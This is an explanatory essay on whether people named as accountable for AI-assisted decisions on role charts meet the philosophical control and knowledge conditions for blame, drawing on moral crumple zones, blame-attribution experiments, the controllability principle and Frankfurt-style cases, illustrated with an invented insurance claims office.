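# Testing Accountability Assignments for AI-Assisted Decisions by the Control and Knowledge Conditions of Moral Responsibility

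## Role charts, kinds of responsibility and misplaced blame

A role chart is a table that lists an organization's tasks or decisions and records who does each one, who answers for it, who advises on it and who hears about it. Organizations also use these charts for AI-assisted decisions, in which an AI system supplies the recommendation, draft or action and the organization holds a person to account for the result. The named person is the person the chart lists as accountable.

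Managers fill in a role chart before anything has gone wrong, and being named in it does not by itself make someone deserve blame afterwards. Philosophers who write on moral responsibility generally hold that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, enough about it. A chart provides neither, so a manager can be accountable on paper for a decision they had no power to change and no means of checking. Testing an accountability assignment means looking for evidence that the named person meets both the control and the knowledge conditions.

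### The RACI chart

The common form of role chart is the RACI chart, whose letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Morgan (2017), in *How to Do RACI Charting and Analysis*, describes it as a matrix that sets an organization's activities or decision-making authorities against its people or roles, with a letter where the two meet. CWDS's *Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed (RACI)*, a definition from the California state government, covers tasks, milestones and key decisions. Whoever is responsible does the work, and whoever is accountable answers for it. Those consulted give advice, and those informed are told what happened.

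The most important rule is that each row has exactly one A, because if two people are accountable for the same decision, each can leave it to the other. Practice on the R varies more. Many practitioners let several people share it, while UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* asks for one R on every row and discourages more. Another common recommendation is to place both letters at the lowest reasonable level, so that a chief executive is not accountable for project invoices.

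RACI is a form of responsibility charting, a management technique for settling who takes what part in a decision. Managers list the decisions people disagree over and the people or units involved, then agree on a short code for how far each takes part. The project-management guide *Role & Responsibility Charting* describes the aim as aligning what a person thinks their job is, what others expect of it and how the person actually does it. Morgan's signs that a chart is overdue include a boss who overrules decisions at will, slow approval for the simplest item and several people building a spreadsheet on the same data. Assigning a single A (accountable) per row is a good remedy for these coordination problems, but it is a poor record of who shaped a decision, because it marks only one person even when several did.

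### Five kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the many meanings of "responsible" with the story of a ship's captain who was in charge of the safety of passengers and crew, got drunk every night of the voyage and lost the ship, with many lives. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme and separates causal, role, liability and moral responsibility. For a named person, it is useful to divide moral responsibility further into answerability and blameworthiness, because a person can owe an explanation without having done wrong.

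The captain's role duty was to keep the people on board safe. It came with the post, so he would have had it even if the voyage had ended well. Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the loss. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The captain's drunken command meets this test, and so does the winter storm, which nobody would blame. The test is easy to meet, so many people and things can be causes of the same loss.

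Answerability means that others may properly ask someone for an explanation and a justification. The families of the dead could ask this of a sober captain who had done everything right, and a good answer would end the matter. Blameworthiness means deserving blame, as the drunken captain does but the sober one does not. Liability is exposure to a legal or contractual sanction or a duty to pay. Hart's captain was held liable in criminal and civil proceedings, but a blameless person can also be liable, such as a shipowner who must pay for an employee's faults.

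Porter and colleagues treat role duty as necessary but not sufficient for liability and moral accountability. They describe punishing role-holders who do not meet the other requirements as "scapegoating". They also warn against blaming the human nearest to an AI system's failure just because that person contributed to it, as the nearest human usually did. They cite NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues reply that nobody can learn how a harm came about without discussing causes, and they propose keeping the kinds of responsibility distinct instead.

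### Two conditions on blame

The control condition requires that the person had enough power over the act or the outcome. A captain locked in his cabin by mutineers does not meet this condition, despite his rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a standard reading on which this power is the ability to have done otherwise. Some philosophers think it is enough that the person acted on reasons of their own.

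The epistemic condition requires that the person knew enough, or should have known enough. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. Because the condition includes what a person should have known, it does not excuse everyone who fails to look. A captain who never reads the weather forecast, for example, cannot excuse himself by saying that the storm surprised him.

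### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish came to the problem through aviation. In 2015 she and Tim Hwang published *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a working paper on twentieth-century litigation over aircraft autopilots. Autopilots had taken over most of the flying, but American federal rules still made the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the "final authority" over its operation, and courts upheld this. For certification, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover itself went badly, the failure was attributed to the pilot.

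Elish (2019; preprint 2016) extended the argument to other accidents in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The first was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, while valves left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply. The control room had no indicator for the position of those valves and no direct reading of the water level. The operators inferred the level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

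Others had controlled much of this. Designers chose the displays. Plant managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and workers had orders to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Even so, a *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

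Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. On an Airbus A330, the flight computer normally overrides any pilot input that would stall the aircraft. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot lost the readings it needed, and control passed to the pilots in a mode without that protection. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up. His colleague tried to lower it, but neither could feel the other's input through the controls. At extreme angles the stall warning stopped, and it returned whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the right correction set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring such systems, and Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model, though not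 yet on this aircraft. French investigators listed a combination of causes, but American news outlets led with the pilots.

Elish grants that the pilots had the knowledge and the time to recover from what was, at that altitude, a fairly simple stall, but she argues that their share of the blame was disproportionate. She calls the position of such people a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if nobody intends this.

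The same pattern seemed to appear after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the Volvo's built-in automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had also contributed to the crash, because she had been looking down.

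Elish also describes a case in which blame fell on the machine and its manufacturer instead of the human operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press wrote of a "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Technicians had no sign of the malfunction except patients' pain, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. This evidence suggests that crumple zones form most easily when a dramatic event makes the news before anyone has worked out who controlled what. A role chart can put an operator in the same position in advance. The advice to set accountability at the lowest reasonable level is sensible for getting work done, but it also moves the A towards the nearest human operator.

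### Whom observers blame

Elish worked largely from press coverage of a handful of famous accidents, chosen because they illustrate her concept. These cases show that misplaced blame occurs, but not how often. Experiments with invented cases come closer to isolating the effect of the machine. Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared the driving and a pedestrian died. When only one of the two had erred, participants blamed whichever one had erred. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine acting as main driver scored 57.2 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it behaved identically in both versions.

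Across four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. A human worked with an AI system in one version and with another human in the other. Participants learned that an internal investigation had traced an error, such as discriminatory lending or loans too large for the borrowers, to the team. Nothing in the story indicated which member had erred. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

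In every study, the human was assigned a larger share of responsibility when working with an AI than with a human colleague. When participants judged an employee from outside and the error was a batch of wrong file numbers, the employee's share was 64.96 with an AI teammate and 53.83 with a colleague. People who imagined themselves in the job also took on more with an AI, at 47.81 against 40.81 in the first study, a small difference, and 55.64 against 45.30 in the last. These differences seem to arise partly because participants saw the human as the more autonomous member of the team. That perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. The researchers did not preregister the studies. The scale also covered only two parties, so participants could not assign responsibility to the bank, the vendor or whoever had designed the workflow,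 which limits what can be concluded from the size of the human's share.

An experiment by Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, appears to point the other way. They gave each of 300 adults one of three accounts of a legal decision that turned out badly because the process gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first account, the AI only searched and organized documents. In the second, it made a recommendation that the human reviewer could inspect, revise or reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. Across the three accounts, ratings of the reviewer's responsibility on a seven-point scale fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

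The two results are compatible. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, while Liu and Li compared a larger role for the AI with a smaller one. Liu and Li also told participants what the reviewer was able to do, which the bank stories left open. Plausibly, observers blame a person less when they learn how little that person could control, and otherwise assume the person was in charge. Neither experiment tests this directly, and Liu and Li changed several features of their accounts at once, so their results don't show which change affected the ratings. If this explanation is right, how well a named person is protected from blame depends heavily on whether anyone recorded the limits of their control before the investigation started.

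People inside such a system may judge themselves similarly. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated drone while an AI narrowed their choice of interventions to six, four, two or one. Those left with one felt less responsible when the drone crashed.

An AI system cannot properly hold an A on a role chart, which raises the question of what happens to the blame people would like to put on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each judged two cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a data loss or a fake kidnapping by cloned voice, and split the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person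 and asked for a new split among the remaining three. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed it, depending on how one counts. That range is too wide to support a precise claim, but it shows that blame taken off the AI does not reliably move to the company that deployed it.

### An invented claims office

The following office and its figures are invented. It handles 1,000 insurance claims a day. An AI system recommends payment on 700 of them and denial on 300, and five claims officers make the decisions. Each officer has 420 working minutes a day, and reading a file properly takes 8 minutes. On a typical day the officers overturn 15 of the recommended denials and none of the recommended payments, so 715 claimants receive payment and 285 do not.

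| Person or group in the invented office | Part in the claims |
|---|---|
| Five claims officers | Decide the claims |
| Claims manager | Accountable for the decisions on the role chart |
| Model owner | Sets the threshold at which the AI recommends denial |
| Operations director | Sets the number of staff |
| Vendor | Built the model |
| Compliance | Informed once a month |

The five officers have 2,100 minutes a day between them, or 2.1 minutes a claim, but reading every file properly would take 8,000 minutes. An officer who reads properly can finish 52 files a day, so even if the five ignored every recommended payment, they could read only 260 of the 300 recommended denials. The 15 reversals do not show which files the officers read, because that number could result from an accurate model with careful officers or from a poor model with officers who mostly click through.

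Suppose that one of the 285 denials is wrong and the claimant complains. Under the chart, the claims manager has a role duty over the decision and must answer the complaint. The officer who let the denial stand, the model owner who set the threshold, the operations director who set the staffing and the vendor who supplied the model may all have helped cause the error. Whether the manager deserves blame depends on what they could have changed and what they could have known, and they set neither the threshold nor the number of officers.

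## Decide what the accountable person is being asked to bear

A short argument connects the two conditions on blame with the letter A on a role chart:

1. Naming someone as accountable for a decision exposes them to blame or sanction.
2. Exposing someone to blame or sanction is fair only if they have enough control over the decision and enough knowledge of it.
3. So it is unfair to name someone who lacks either.

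The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises need qualifying. Some organizations use the A only to assign a duty to explain or to see that a piece of work gets done. There are also respectable reasons to impose some burdens on people who have done nothing wrong. With these qualifications, the conclusion depends on the burden, because a duty to explain, a reprimand and a lost bonus are fair under different conditions. So the first step is to find out which of these a particular A carries.

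### What an A exposes someone to

Management researchers often define accountability broadly. *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change* (2020) adopts a definition that covers what a manager "should be able and obliged to explain, justify and take responsibility" for. Explaining and justifying amount to answerability, but "take responsibility" is vaguer and could mean anything from an apology to a resignation.

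Many A's carry an even lighter burden. The person accountable for publishing the monthly figures usually has to chase colleagues until the figures appear, and nobody thinks of this as exposure to blame, so Premise 1 is false for that row. The person needs the means to chase colleagues, but what they knew raises no moral question.

Being open to blame if one is at fault is different from being blamed whether or not one is. Surgeons accept the first, and that is fair. The difference depends on whether a good defence is accepted. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish several replies a person can give when called to answer for a harm. Someone who offers a justification denies that the conduct was wrong. Someone who offers an excuse admits that something went wrong but gives a reason why blame would be unfair, such as ignorance they could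 not have been expected to remedy. A person can also reply that their role did not require them to prevent the harm, or that their conduct did not produce it. If an organization accepts these replies when they are true, the A exposes a person mainly to questions. If it ignores them, the A exposes the person to blame even when they lacked control or knowledge, and premise 1 holds in the form the argument needs.

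The best evidence of what the A is being asked to bear is what happened to earlier named people after something went wrong. The disciplinary policy, the bonus terms and the letters sent to complainants also help, but the chart itself rarely settles the question. It helps to ask whether anyone has ever said "I had no power over that" and what followed. A written no-blame policy can mislead, because a manager whom nobody formally blamed may still be passed over for promotion. Outsiders will not have read the policy, and in experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants gave a human a larger share of responsibility when the teammate was an AI. Where there is no record of past cases, the cautious assumption is that the A carries blame.

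In the invented claims office, suppose the claims manager's contract includes a yearly bonus of £3,000, which the office withholds if reviewers uphold more than 24 complaints about wrong denials. The manager must also sign the reply to each complaint. This A carries a duty to explain and a financial sanction. Whether it also carries blame depends on what the operations director does when reviewers uphold a twenty-fifth complaint.

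### Sanctions as incentives

Premise 2 also has critics. A familiar defence of holding people accountable regardless of fault is that it makes them careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version to Moritz Schlick, who argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish or reward so that people behave better. J.J.C. Smart later argued that calling someone responsible for an act means, in part, that they would have refrained if given a motive. On this view, the claims manager need not have known about any particular error, because the threat of losing the bonus gives them a reason to look for errors.

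R. Jay Wallace objects that blame is an attitude towards a particular person for something they did, and an account based on useful effects leaves this out. Such an account could also, in exceptional cases, recommend treating people as blameworthy when everyone knows they are innocent. A firm might find that dismissing one manager after every scandal keeps the others alert. This would be a reason to expect more dismissals, but not evidence that any of those managers deserved it. The appeal to incentives therefore seems to fail as a defence of blame, though it works better as a defence of sanctions that carry no accusation, such as a bonus formula.

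The incentive defence doesn't require the person to know about the particular error, but it still requires some power to prevent errors of that kind, because a penalty can only change what happens if the person can make the harm less likely. Suppose the model owner in the invented office moves the threshold so that the AI recommends 360 denials a day instead of 300. The five officers can read at most 260 files properly, so at least 100 recommended denials now go unread, up from 40. The manager is more likely to lose the bonus but has the same options as before. If complaining to the model owner never has any effect, the sanction gives nobody a useful motive.

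### The controllability principle and Simons's reply

Accounting researchers have long had a version of this dispute. Under the controllability principle, superiors hold managers responsible only for results they control through their own actions. Its defenders say that less controllable measures weaken motivation and cause stress. Agency theorists, who study contracts between someone who delegates work and someone who does it, add that managers carry too much risk if their pay depends on much more than they have the right to decide, and that pay based on much less leaves out a good part of the job.

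Robert Simons, a management scholar at Harvard, thinks the principle is too restrictive. *Designing High-Performance Jobs* (Simons, 2005) describes every job by four adjustable ranges: control, accountability, influence and support. Control covers all the resources a manager commands, not just the people who report to them. Accountability is the range of results on which superiors judge the manager. Influence is how far the manager must reach beyond their own unit to get things done, and support is the help they can expect from others. Simons's rule is that an employee's supply of organizational resources should equal their demand for them, so accountability can be wider than control if other people's support makes up the difference.

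Simons calls the excess of accountability over control the entrepreneurial gap. He and Antonio Dávila studied how the German company Henkel used it between 2008 and 2013, after announcing a new strategy. Senior managers made accountability wider than control to encourage initiative. They changed the company's structure first, then its culture, and then its performance measures and incentives, including demotions for underperformance. The share price rose from between €25 and €29 in April 2008 to €73 in April 2013. This is weak evidence that the gap itself caused the rise, because the study covered one company with no comparison, many things changed at once, and the period began just before a global financial crisis. *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change* also leaves open whether the improvement would last.

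Zureich (2023), in *The (Un)Controllability Principle*, found experimentally that participants made better decisions when their pay depended partly on factors they could not control, such as the performance of peers. This happened even though their economic incentives were weaker, and the improvement was larger when the uncontrollable factors were more informative. Zureich argues that people focused on a goal ignore information that seems irrelevant to it, and that being paid on something makes it seem relevant. By the same mechanism, a claims manager whose bonus depended on the model's error rate might learn more about the model.

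Holding people accountable for things they don't fully control has both benefits and drawbacks. Goizueta Business School's *Managers' performance measures and their work behavior* reports a survey of 432 managers by Karl Schuhmacher and three co-authors. Less controllable measures were associated with more stress but also with more initiative, as managers interpreted their roles more flexibly and worked with peers on problems they could not solve alone. A multi-year study of Swedish municipalities, which the Stockholm School of Economics summarizes in *What is controllability in municipality governance?*, found that strict readings of the controllability principle could hinder dialogue with citizens and work across departments, while loose readings frustrated professionals who felt accountable for things beyond their control.

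The accountable person's rank also matters. *Application of the controllability principle and managerial performance* surveyed 440 managers and found that applying the principle affected performance only through how managers perceived their roles. The effect was insignificant for top-level managers, who seemed to cope better with what they could not control. This suggests that the usual advice to put the A at the lowest reasonable level leaves the gap between accountability and control with the people least able to cope with it.

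Simons and Zureich defend a wide basis for targets and pay. An A on one AI-assisted decision is different, and the Henkel study helps explain why. Someone judged on profit can accept higher advertising costs in return for higher sales, but someone judged on every line of the income statement cannot. A manager who answers for each of 285 denials a day is closer to the second position. They have no good result elsewhere to offset a wrong denial, and a claimant would not accept one if they had. So the case for wide accountability supports a bonus based on the claims department's overall record, but gives much less support to disciplining the manager for one file.

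How much a person controls is also hard to judge. In the four experiments in *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*, superiors and subordinates could disagree about how controllable an outcome was even when its actual controllability was the same. Anyone testing an assignment should therefore rely more on logs, permissions and records of past reversals than on what the named person or their boss says about that person's power.

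### Accepting an office and its rewards

Another defence of exceptions to premise 2 rests on consent. The claims manager applied for the job, knew the terms and takes the salary, so it may seem fair that they also take the losses. This argument works for some losses. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend does not, and nobody needs to show that the guarantor was careless.

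But agreeing to pay does not make someone guilty. It would be odd to reproach the guarantor for the friend's debt. Similarly, the manager's consent to be the named person can make it fair to withhold their bonus, but it cannot make them deserve blame for a denial they could neither prevent nor detect.

Philosophers have disputed a version of this in the military case. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a commander can and must accept, ahead of time, liability to blame and punishment for any harm that autonomous weapons under her command cause. Maximilian Kiener's *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) rejects this and argues that people can instead choose to take on answerability for the harm. That seems more defensible, because a person can promise to give an account of something they did not control and keep that promise.

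Consent also has to be real. The relevant evidence is whether accountability was in the job description when the person accepted the post or was added to the chart later, whether they could have refused it without losing the job, and whether anyone told them how often the system goes wrong. Someone who learns from an incident report that they were accountable did not consent to it. The reward should be related to the risk, and the possible loss should be limited. Losing a £3,000 bonus that was always conditional is easier to justify than losing a career.

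In July 1954 Sir Thomas Dugdale resigned as Britain's agriculture minister over his officials' handling of Crichel Down, farmland in Dorset that the state had bought compulsorily before the war. Such resignations are often cited as proof that high office carries blame for everything below it, but historians disagree about how far Dugdale resigned because of his officials' faults and how far because of his own decisions. In the parliamentary debate, the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister need not defend an official's action that he had neither known about nor approved. The minister still had to account to Parliament for what had gone wrong.

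Maxwell Fyfe's distinction is the useful part of the example. A minister without personal fault still owes an explanation and may lose an office that always depended on political confidence. Neither the duty to explain nor the loss of office shows that the minister deserved blame. The comparison with a claims manager is also weaker than it looks, since ministers can reorganize departments and set policy, which most middle managers cannot do.

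### Strict moral answerability

Kiener's theory of strict moral answerability explains why someone who is not at fault might still owe an account of a harm. He defended it in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) and applied it to AI systems in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). He proposes that causing or contributing to a harm is sufficient to make a person morally answerable for it if they already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. "Strict" means that answerability doesn't require fault, negligence or ill will.

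Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. He is answerable for the death because he caused it and because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. Kiener thinks the child's parents can require him to acknowledge his part, explain what happened from his side, describe the precautions he took and reassure them that he meant no disregard for their child. He does not have to give a sophisticated reconstruction of the accident, and where everyone knows that he drove well, "I did my best, but I failed" may be enough.

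Kiener explains why the driver owes the family an answer by building on John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who doesn't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. The driver had reason to prevent the collision, and since his precautions failed, the next best thing he can do is face the family. If he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him, most people would think him callous. Kiener thinks the best explanation of that reaction is that the driver is answerable for the death, but grants that this argument is not conclusive.

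On David Shoemaker's account, by contrast, a faultless driver is not answerable, because people are answerable for what reflects their judgment and the driver has no judgment to revise. Shoemaker adds that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against one's conduct, which the driver lacked because he couldn't foresee the collision. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, since he could take precautions against accidents in general. Baum and colleagues adopt this reply for people who oversee AI agents.

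The reply is plausible for drivers, who can slow down and check their brakes. It also shows that strict answerability has more conditions than its name suggests. Strict answerability does not require fault or foresight of the particular harm, but it relies on an obligation and on some chance to take precautions. If a chart names a manager who could not audit a sample of decisions, could not alert anyone to a problem and had no say in how the work was organized, Kiener's defence does not obviously apply, because the organization has assigned a duty without giving the manager any means of carrying it out.

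Strict answerability does not justify blame, punishment or a demand for compensation. Under strict liability in law, by contrast, a person may have to pay or face conviction however careful they were. Someone who is strictly answerable can avert blame by showing that they took due care. If their answer reveals carelessness, the carelessness may justify blame. Critics may say that this is too thin to count as moral responsibility, or that people who suffer harm want someone to blame. Kiener responds by asking what need for blame would remain once there was a fair and workable practice of answering. For someone testing a role chart, whether strict answerability counts as moral responsibility matters less than what it allows others to demand. An A that is fair only on Kiener's grounds entitles them to an explanation and nothing more.

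Many people can also easily meet Kiener's condition at once. In the invented office, everyone who helped cause a wrong denial, from the claims officer to the vendor's engineers, had some obligation to guard against it. Kiener argues that adding more people does not reduce each person's responsibility, so all of them are answerable, although the size of their contributions may affect how strong their duty is and whom the claimant should approach first. Someone whose work played no part in the harm, such as the designer of an unused backup system, is not answerable.

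This leads to a dilemma, because asking everyone for an answer is impractical and picking out a few people arbitrarily is unjust. A single A solves the practical problem, since the claimant knows whom to ask, but it is still unjust if the choice is arbitrary. Kiener suggests that taking responsibility voluntarily can help, because the person gives others permission to hold them answerable. A claims manager who agreed to speak for the process, and who can get answers from the model owner and the vendor, is a reasonable choice. If the vendor refuses to tell the manager anything, the manager can still apologize and describe their own part, but can't give the claimant the reasons for the decision.

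### Moral luck

Suppose two officers in the invented office each confirm a recommended denial without opening the file, though both have plenty of time. The AI system's recommendation is correct in the first case. In the second, the system has misread a date, and a family with a valid claim spends the winter under a leaking roof.

The two officers did the same thing, with the same control and the same opportunity to know better. Only the second caused harm, and that depended on a date in a file neither had read. Philosophers call it moral luck when people seem to deserve different judgments because of something that was not up to them. If blame requires control, it is hard to see why the second officer should deserve more blame. Many people still feel that the second has more to answer for. A common middle position is that both are equally to blame for their carelessness, but the second is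 also to blame for what the family went through that winter.

The disagreement matters less for a duty to explain, because on any view that duty depends on the outcome. The family in the second case can properly ask for an answer, while in the first there is nothing to ask about. The unlucky officer carries an extra burden, but a light one. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that accepting some exposure to luck is part of holding a role.

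Because luck affects outcomes, organizations should take care in how they find cases for blame and sanctions. Complaints lead investigators to decisions that turned out badly, so investigators miss the careless officer whose denials happened to be correct. If the office disciplines only the equally careless officer whose denial was wrong, it is punishing that officer for a misread date as much as for leaving the file unopened. A better practice is to sample decisions that nobody has complained about and judge each by what the officer could have seen at the time. If the sample also shows that officers normally leave files unopened on busy days, the investigation should turn to staffing.

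### Matching the burden to the tests

The original argument holds for blame and for sanctions that punish a fault. It is too strong when a person is asked to give an explanation or to bear a loss they freely agreed to. In the invented office, the manager's duty to sign replies is fair if they can get the records and had some way to guard against wrong denials. The bonus clause is fair only if they accepted it freely and can help reduce the number of upheld complaints. A reprimand for a particular denial would require showing that the manager could have changed that decision and knew, or should have known, that it was wrong.

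| Burden | What it involves | Tests to pass before it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Acknowledge the harm, give reasons, describe the precautions | The person contributed to the harm or freely agreed to answer for it; their role included guarding against it; they could take some precaution; they can get the records they need |
| Be blamed | Censure for a fault | The person could have changed the decision; they knew or should have known that it was wrong; if either test fails, an earlier choice of theirs passes both |
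| Be sanctioned for a fault | Discipline, demotion or dismissal | Both tests for blame; a penalty in proportion to the fault; the same treatment for people who did the same thing without causing harm |
| Be sanctioned without fault | An agreed cost, such as a conditional bonus | Free and informed acceptance; a reward that reflects the risk; a limit on the loss; some power to make the harm less likely; no accusation of wrongdoing |

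## Test whether the person could have changed the decision

The first test for blame is control, and philosophers apply two rival standards to it. One requires that the person could have acted differently, while the other requires only that they acted through their own functioning judgment, even if they could not have avoided what they did. The two standards give the same result in most jobs, but they can give different results when someone uses software, because an interface can offer a choice that has no effect.

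### The ability to do otherwise

People accused of something often say "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) interprets such excuses as appeals to the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done something else. On this view, a claims officer is responsible for a denial only if she could have decided differently.

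Much of the philosophical interest in this principle comes from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Anyone testing a role chart can set determinism aside, because if it excuses anyone, it excuses everyone on the chart. They only need to ask what this person, in this job, could have done that day in the ordinary sense.

A tester has to find out both whether a different choice would have changed what happened and whether the person was able to make that choice. The first question is easy to test, since the tester can pick the other option and watch what happens. On one traditional definition, it is also the only question, because someone could have done otherwise if they would have done otherwise had they chosen to. This definition is too weak, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on moral responsibility.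 A person with an overwhelming compulsion might have refrained if they had chosen to, yet they were unable to make that choice.

### Frankfurt's counterexample

*Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise. In its example, Jones is considering an action that Black wants him to take. If Jones shows any sign of backing out, Black will interfere with his deliberation to make him take it. Jones decides to act for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible, because Black's readiness to step in played no part in what he did.

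Critics ask how Black knows what Jones will do. If an earlier sign guarantees Jones's choice, the choice was already determined, and philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If no sign guarantees it, Jones could perhaps still have chosen differently. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out another objection, that Jones keeps a "flicker" of freedom because he could have produced the sign that triggers Black. Frankfurt answers that such a sign comes before any decision and is too slight to make someone responsible. In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, Alvarez argues that the example is incoherent because it needs a mechanism that could cause a person to perform an action they cannot avoid, and nothing produced that way would count as the person acting.

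Frankfurt later said he had mainly wanted to show that "making an action unavoidable is not the same thing as bringing it about". This more modest point seems to survive the objections, and it applies directly to organizations. A firm can guarantee that a claimant goes unpaid without that guarantee being the reason the claimant isn't paid.

### Guidance control

If responsibility does not require alternatives, something else must distinguish Jones from a man whose hand someone else is moving. The best-known proposal is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book, which gives a full account of the control a person can have without alternatives. Fischer had already argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that even a philosopher who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can accept Frankfurt's point.

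Fischer and Ravizza give the example of a driving-school car with two sets of controls. The learner steers right. The instructor approves and does nothing, but she would have forced the car right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else, so the learner could not have made it go left. Fischer and Ravizza say that the learner has guidance control in steering the car right. She lacks what they call regulative control, the power to take the car either way, which is roughly the ability to do otherwise.

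Guidance control has two parts. The first is ownership, which requires that the decision-making process behind the act be the person's own. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make a process their own by coming to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets of praise and blame when they act on that process. A decision that a hypnotist planted would not meet this requirement.

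The process must also respond to reasons, which requires both receptivity, the capacity to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. For receptivity, Fischer and Ravizza require a person to recognize reasons, including moral ones, in a regular and intelligible pattern. For reactivity, they require only that in some possible situation the person would have acted differently because they had sufficient reason to. A claims officer is receptive if she treats a dated photograph of a burst pipe as a strong reason to pay and an undated one as a weaker reason. She is reactive if some reason would lead her to overturn a recommendation.

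Alfred Mele objected that this requires too little reactivity. He imagined a man so afraid of open spaces that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man passes because he reacts to one reason, but few people would blame him for missing his daughter's wedding. An officer so frightened of her supervisor that she would reverse a denial only to save a life would pass too. A sensible standard for a claims office is that officers can act on the kinds of reasons that claim files normally contain.

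### An officer whose override button does nothing

In the invented claims office, suppose that a software update has disabled the override button for recommended denials. The button still lights up when an officer clicks it, but the claim stays denied. One officer, who does not know this, reads a file and sees that the claim is valid. She dislikes the claimant and gladly confirms the denial. She has no other way to get the claim paid.

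Under both standards, she is responsible for approving the denial. She could have clicked the override button or refused to confirm, so she could have acted otherwise. She also acted on her own judgment, because she recognized the reason to pay and set it aside. Her case is simpler than Jones's because the software does not interfere with her deliberation, so the objections about signs, flickers and forced actions do not arise. However, her choice could not affect whether the claimant received any money.

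The standards can give different answers about the outcome. If responsibility for an outcome requires the ability to prevent it, she is not responsible for the claimant going unpaid. Under guidance control, the answer depends on how the software issues denials. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the process that actually led from the act to the outcome was sensitive to the act, leaving aside any backup that never came into play. Suppose the system sends the denial letter because she clicked "confirm", and would have sent the same letter if she had clicked the dead button. The faulty button is then like Black, who stood by and did nothing, and she is responsible for the denial. But if the system sends a letter at six o'clock for every recommended denial, whatever the officers click, her click contributed nothing and she is not responsible for the outcome on either standard.

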